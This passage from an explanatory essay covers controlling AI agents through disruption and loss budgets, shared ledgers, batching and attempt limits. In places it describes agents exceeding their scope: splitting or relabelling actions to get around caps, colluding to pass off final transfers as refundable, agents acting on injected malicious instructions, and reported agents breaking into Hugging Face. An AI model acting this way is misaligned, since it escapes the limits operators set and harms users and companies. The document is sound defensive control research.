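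A ledger could not have divided the charge fairly between Kiro, the engineer and whoever set the permissions. Charging only Kiro would leave the permissions unchanged, while Kiro could do the same thing for somebody else if only the engineer were charged. If Kiro acted under the engineer's identity, the log might not show which of them acted. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production, which makes sense on either account of the cause.

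The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon denied that the event had affected AWS and told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

Attribution is even harder when an agent only gives advice. In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone had removed the reference before a meeting about them. Fortune cited the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the document.

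Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let the engineer's error spread too widely.

An operator who counts only the disruption caused by agents' own actions would have attributed none of this outage to the AI tool, because the engineer made the change. To find out how often such advice causes harm, the operator would also have to record what the agent recommended, which sources it relied on, and whether the engineer followed the recommendation.

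## Does a cap on each action limit the total?

A cap on each action limits the total only if something also limits the number of actions. In the running example, each action is allowed 864,000 user-minutes, so software that checks only this cap will approve any action that uses 800,000. An agent that takes 54 such approved actions in a month, fewer than two a day, uses 54 × 800,000 = 43.2 million user-minutes, which is the whole error budget of the service with one million users. Fifty-four agents could use the same amount by acting once each.

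Since each action may use up to 2% of the budget, an operator could keep the total within budget by allowing at most 50 actions a month. But this would also stop an agent after 50 small restarts that use 10,000 user-minutes each, or just over 1% of the budget in total. It is better to deduct the user-minutes each action uses from a shared balance, which also limits the number of actions. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives this limit as the budget divided by the smallest deduction for an action, rounded down. If each action deducts at least 10,000 user-minutes, the example budget allows at most 4,320 actions. The limit no longer holds if some actions deduct nothing or if the budget refills.

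### Five batches instead of one restart

In the earlier example, the software refused a restart that would cut off 50,000 people for 20 minutes, because users would lose 1 million user-minutes. Suppose the agent then makes five requests, each to restart the servers of 10,000 people. The software allows each one because the loss is only 200,000 user-minutes, but users still lose 1 million in total.

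Engineers often divide changes like this to limit the harm a fault can do. In a canary release, an operator gives a new version to a small share of users and compares them with everyone else before continuing. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives, but only 1% of all requests fail because that version receives 5% of traffic.

Batching reduces the harm from unexpected faults, such as a hidden flaw in the restart that keeps people offline for another hour. It does not reduce the disruption that the operator already expects.

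| How the agent restarts the servers | User-minutes lost without the flaw | With the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | 1 million | 4 million |
| Five batches, with no checks between them | 1 million | 4 million |
| Five batches, stopping if users do not recover | 1 million | 800,000 |

Batching helps only in the last row, and only if the agent waits long enough to see the flaw. In this example, it can't see the flaw until the 20 minutes are up, so five batches take at least 100 minutes. Google also warns that a fault that appears only under heavy load probably won't show up at a quiet hour. It strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results.

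An operator can keep this benefit and still stop agents from evading the cap, by charging related batches to one account. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves that splitting an action then saves nothing. Each charge depends on how much disruption the account already contains:

charge = Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

E is the disruption so far, ΔE is what the new action adds, and Φ is any function that starts at zero and never falls. When the software adds up the charges, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ squares the disruption, measured in units of 100,000 user-minutes, the charge for the undivided restart is 10² = 100. The charges for the five batches are 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36, which also add up to 100.

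The proof applies only within one account. If the agent opened a new session for each batch and each session started from zero, each batch would count as 4 and the whole restart as 20. Chen warns that agents could also relabel actions or work through other agents, and leaves it to the operator to design accounts that link such actions. For repairs, the operator could link everything done for the same incident. If the cap of 864,000 applied to the linked total, the software would refuse the fifth batch, leaving a fifth of the servers unrepaired. The software should therefore assess the whole plan before the first batch starts.

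### Fifty buyers and one price alert

Agents can also exceed a shared limit without trying to evade anything. Mohammadi designed the irreversibility budget for companies with many agents, each acting within its own limits. The budget is a running total of unrecoverable losses, kept separately for each "principal": the agent, its workflow, and the "tenant", the customer that owns all the agents.

The runtime, the trusted software that carries out agents' actions, charges these accounts before an action takes effect:

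1. It identifies the type of action from the tool and the request, without relying on the agent's description. If it can't identify the type, it uses the most expensive one that matches.
2. It estimates the loss that would remain after any refund, cancellation or other recovery. It uses a cautious estimate, such as one that is high enough in 95% of cases.
3. In one indivisible step, it checks the accounts of the agent, the workflow and the tenant. If the charge would exceed any of the three budgets, it refuses the action. Otherwise it reserves the amount in all three.
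4. It confirms the charge once the action takes effect, or cancels the reservation if the action does not go ahead.

Mohammadi tested the idea on 50 simulated purchasing agents. Each could spend up to $50,000 on an order, and the typical order was about $15,000. The company would tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses. It could recover three quarters of an order's value on average, but to be safe, the runtime charged 52% of the order's value against the $250,000 budget. A $15,000 order therefore used $7,800 of the budget, although the average loss on an order that size was $3,750.

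Ordinary buying used about 85% of the budget. A price alert then made each agent 100 times as likely to propose a purchase, for 50 of the simulation's 1,000 time steps. Local checks, the main comparison, capped each order and limited how often each agent could buy. They approved every order, and losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the limit and averaged about 48% of it.

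With ten agents, the local checks were safe. With 200 agents, losses reached 9.7 times the limit, and with 1,000 they reached 48 times. The 48-fold figure is largely a result of the set-up, because the company's limit stayed at $250,000 as the number of agents grew. Between 50 agents and 1,000, the number of agents and the losses both grew 20-fold. The result is still a useful warning to any operator who sets a cap for ten agents and keeps it after adding hundreds more.

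Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker that halted all buying once losses reached the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker measured them instantly, but at 2.2 times when the measurements were 50 steps late. In another test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces. The local checks let all of it through, while the shared budget allowed only $459,000, however small the pieces. A cap on the face value of all orders would also have limited losses, but on a mix of refundable and final orders, the shared budget let through 1.8 times as much business as the cap did.

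The shared budget admitted only 14% of the purchases proposed during the burst and left too little for ordinary buying until the next period. Letting an authority approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93% of ordinary buying after the burst. This added $75,000 of possible losses, which the runtime recorded as approved exceptions.

### When the prices are wrong

The shared budget limits what the runtime charges. It limits real losses only if the charges are high enough.

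| Pricing problem | Result in the simulation |
| --- | --- |
| Charges are half what they should be | Losses exceed the limit in 32% of runs |
| Charges are four times what they should be | Only 5% of the proposed value goes ahead |
| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | Losses exceed the limit in 77% of runs |
| The share recovered falls from 75% to 25% during the burst | Losses exceed the limit in 59% of runs |

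Overcharging is the safer mistake, because people notice when agents can't do their work. Undercharging goes unnoticed until the losses arrive.

In the last row's case, no agent is dishonest and each price is correct under normal conditions. The same event that made everyone buy also made the orders harder to cancel. Raising prices during the burst helped only if the runtime detected the problem almost immediately. With a five-step delay, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and a ten-step delay was as bad as no detection.

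Agents often react the same way to the same event. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. When agents working on different tasks encountered the same malicious instruction in shared data, an average of 84% took the same outside action. The runs were tests rather than live deployments, but they support the simulation's assumption that one trigger can affect many agents.

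The budget in these experiments was in dollars, not user-minutes. Shared accounts, reservations and having something other than the agent set the amount deducted for each action would work for either unit. The discount for recovery would not work for user-minutes, because restoring a service doesn't give people back the minutes they lost. The equivalent risk for user-minutes is that many rollbacks fail together. Suppose ten agents each change a setting for 10,000 people and expect to reverse any mistake within two minutes. The ledger reserves 10 × 10,000 × 2 = 200,000 user-minutes. If all ten changes fail and the same fault disables the rollback tool for an hour, users lose 6 million minutes.

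Refusing a purchase also does less harm than refusing a repair. During a large outage, many agents may propose repairs at once, and a ledger that admitted only 14% of them could prolong the outage. The simulation probably overstates this problem because it leaves out refunds, which are part of the ledger's design.

### How many attempts should an agent get?

An operator can also limit how many attempts an agent may make. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates how many attempts keep the risk of an "escape" below a chosen level. An escape is an action that has an effect outside the scope the operator approved.

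Each attempt may end the agent's run in one of three ways. The agent finishes the approved task, stops safely by giving up or calling a person, or escapes. Otherwise it tries again, even if the system has just blocked an out-of-scope action. Let e be the chance that an attempt ends in an escape, and h the chance that it ends the run in any way. If these chances never change, the probability of an escape within K attempts is:

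(e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

The largest number of attempts that keeps this probability at or below a tolerance ε is:

K = ln(1 − εh / e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of finishing the task, a 9% chance of a safe stop and a 1% chance of an escape, so h is 20%. If the tolerated chance of an escape is 3%, the formula gives ln(0.4) / ln(0.8) = 4.1, and the agent gets four attempts. The probability of an escape is 2.95% after four attempts and 3.36% after five. If the tolerated chance is 5% or more, the formula sets no limit, because even an agent with unlimited attempts would escape only 5% of the time.

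If the task is impossible, the agent can't finish it, and with unlimited attempts it would escape 10% of the time. If the agent also never gives up, it will eventually escape. Impossible tasks played a part in the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that tasks no model had ever solved were 47 times as likely as other tasks to come up on the agents' unsanctioned message board.

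The formula depends on probabilities that operators rarely know. An agent may take more risks after several failures, or when it can detect that it is on its last attempt. Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations and found none that reported all the information needed to estimate these probabilities.

A limit on each agent's attempts also does little to protect against a large group. If 20 agents act independently and each has a 2.95% chance of escaping in four attempts, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − 0.0295)^20 = 45%. With only one attempt each, the probability is still 18%.

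Escapes are also different from disruption, since an approved restart that cuts off every user is not an escape. An operator could adapt the formula by counting any repair that exceeds its allowance as an escape, and use the result to decide how many repairs an agent may try before calling an engineer. This would limit the chance of a single oversized outage, but many smaller outages could still use up the budget.

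### Dividing one budget among many agents

As Patil's example of two restarts showed, agents that check a shared budget separately can overspend it. Telling agents how much is left does not reliably fix this. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave teams of three agents a software task with a limit of 20 commands per team. Without enforcement, they used 57 to 72. Showing them a live count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit. When software refused the 21st command, all five teams stopped at 20. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for one agent and six for another also kept teams within the limit. Teams under either form of enforcement made at least as much progress as those without it. Each method was tested in only five runs, but the difference between showing the limit and enforcing it was large.

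GitLab, which runs a website for developing software, sets quotas for groups of people. According to GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets*, every product group has the same objective of 99.95% availability, which allows about 20 minutes of unavailability per 28 days, regardless of the group's size or how many features it owns. Software records which feature each request used, and a failed or slow request counts against the group that owned the feature at the time, according to GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets for Stage Groups*.

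If every group meets its objective, the whole site does too, because each group's budget is a share of its own traffic. Suppose three groups handle 70 million, 29 million and 1 million requests, and each may fail 0.05% of them. Their budgets are 35,000, 14,500 and 500 failed requests, which add up to 50,000, or 0.05% of the total. Twenty minutes for each group therefore does not add up to hours for the site.

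An operator could copy this by giving each service a budget that is a share of its own user-minutes, which all the agents working on that service would share. Giving every agent the same number of minutes would not work, because agents have no traffic of their own. If ten agents can each affect every user and each is allowed 43.2 bad minutes, together they could cause 432 bad minutes.

GitLab's limit is also less strict than an agent would need. A group that uses more than 20 minutes must put reliability ahead of new features, and it may face further restrictions after three such months in a row. GitLab also grants exceptions, including a temporary objective of 99.79% for one group, which allows about 85 minutes. A monthly review may be enough for developers, but an agent can use up a month's budget in under an hour.

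Fixed shares can leave budget unused when an agent needs it. If ten agents each have 4.32 million user-minutes, the software must refuse a repair that would use 5 million, even if the other nine agents have used nothing. An operator can instead set larger shares that add up to more than the budget, and enforce a limit on the total as well. In Mohammadi's simulation, a rogue workflow was using up the shared budget, and capping each workflow at 60% raised the work that a normal workflow could complete from 48% to 89%. Two workflows could not together use 120% of the budget, because the runtime also checked the total.

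When an agent delegates work, the operator can deduct the sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. *Concordat* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, does this for tokens, tool calls and dollars. Deducting allowances would prevent the problem with Muruaga's inherited ceiling, under which ten sub-agents could together use three times the original amount. An early version of the software accepted negative allowances, so giving a sub-agent −100 would have added 100 to its parent's budget. The next version fixed this.

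### Two safe actions at the same moment

A shared ledger must check the balance and reserve the amount an action will use in one step, as Kubernetes does. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, does this for daily, weekly and monthly limits together.

The number of user-minutes reserved for each action can still be wrong if the software calculates each one separately. On the service with ten cells, draining one at peak causes almost no loss of service. If two agents each drain a different cell, the remaining eight can serve only 960,000 of the million users. At least 40,000 people lose service, which comes to 800,000 user-minutes after 20 minutes, and an overload could affect many more. The software would have reserved almost no user-minutes for either drain. To prevent this, it must calculate the harm from the second drain as if the first had already happened.

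An outage at Amazon's cloud in October 2025 began with two automated programs simultaneously updating the address records for DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, one program was slow and applied an old plan because its check was out of date by the time it acted. The other deleted that plan while it was in use, which removed every address for the database in that region.

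InfoQ (2025) reported that AWS called the root cause of the DynamoDB disruption a "latent race condition". The whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). The two programs involved were not AI agents, but agents that check a condition and act on it later could make the same mistake. A cap on each action in user-minutes would probably not have helped, because a routine address update should not disrupt service for users.

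### One fault in several services

The DynamoDB failure also stopped customers from starting new virtual machines and running some of their programs. If each service has its own budget, software may underestimate the harm from an action that affects several services. Suppose an agent restarts a shared component, and each of ten services loses 500,000 user-minutes. Each loss is below an allowance of 864,000, so the restart passes all ten checks even though the services lose 5 million user-minutes in total. To catch this, the software should deduct each loss from that service's budget and also check the total against a company-wide limit.

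An automated repair system can also affect places its operator did not intend. Google Cloud (2019) reported that in June 2019, maintenance software meant to stop programs in one location also stopped the programs controlling the network in other locations, because of a bug and two misconfigurations. Customers in several regions had network problems lasting from 3 hours 19 minutes to 4 hours 25 minutes. Google suspended the software and said it would make its systems reject such requests whatever their origin, a fixed limit that would apply even when no budget had been spent.

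GitLab's quotas have a related problem, because a failure of the shared database counts against every group that depends on it. GitLab expects short failures to have little effect over 28 days and can adjust the figures by hand, but a total 20-minute failure would use almost every group's whole budget. If more than five groups with significant traffic exceed their budgets in a month, engineers look for a common cause before publishing the report. An agent operator could apply the same test within minutes and pause all agents if several of their actions went wrong together.

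### The last night of the month

If the error budget resets on the first of the month, agents could use 43.2 million user-minutes on the evening of 31 January and another 43.2 million the next morning. Users would experience the equivalent of an 86-minute total outage within a day, with both months still within budget.

Google recommends a rolling window because users do not forget an outage when a new month begins. Each day, the operator counts the disruption over the preceding four weeks, so an outage on 31 January still counts for most of February. A window of whole weeks also always contains the same number of weekends.

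A rolling window alone would still let agents use the whole budget in one hour. Limits over shorter periods, like those in *AESP*, slow them down. With a daily limit of 10% of the budget, or 4.32 million user-minutes, the software would refuse the sixth action of 800,000 in a day. The 54 actions would then take at least 11 days, which gives people time to notice. The operator must also make sure every request counts against these limits. *AESP* approves a payment if any one of an agent's policies allows it, so adding a looser policy can let through payments that a stricter one would reject.

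Misuse is harder to stop when it is spread over several budget periods. Mohammadi simulated an attacker who spread a campaign over three periods, with the budget resetting each time, and 72% of the campaign got through. A single limit over all three periods either blocked ordinary work or had no effect. Thurgood's quarterly rule for recurring outages might catch a similar pattern in repairs.
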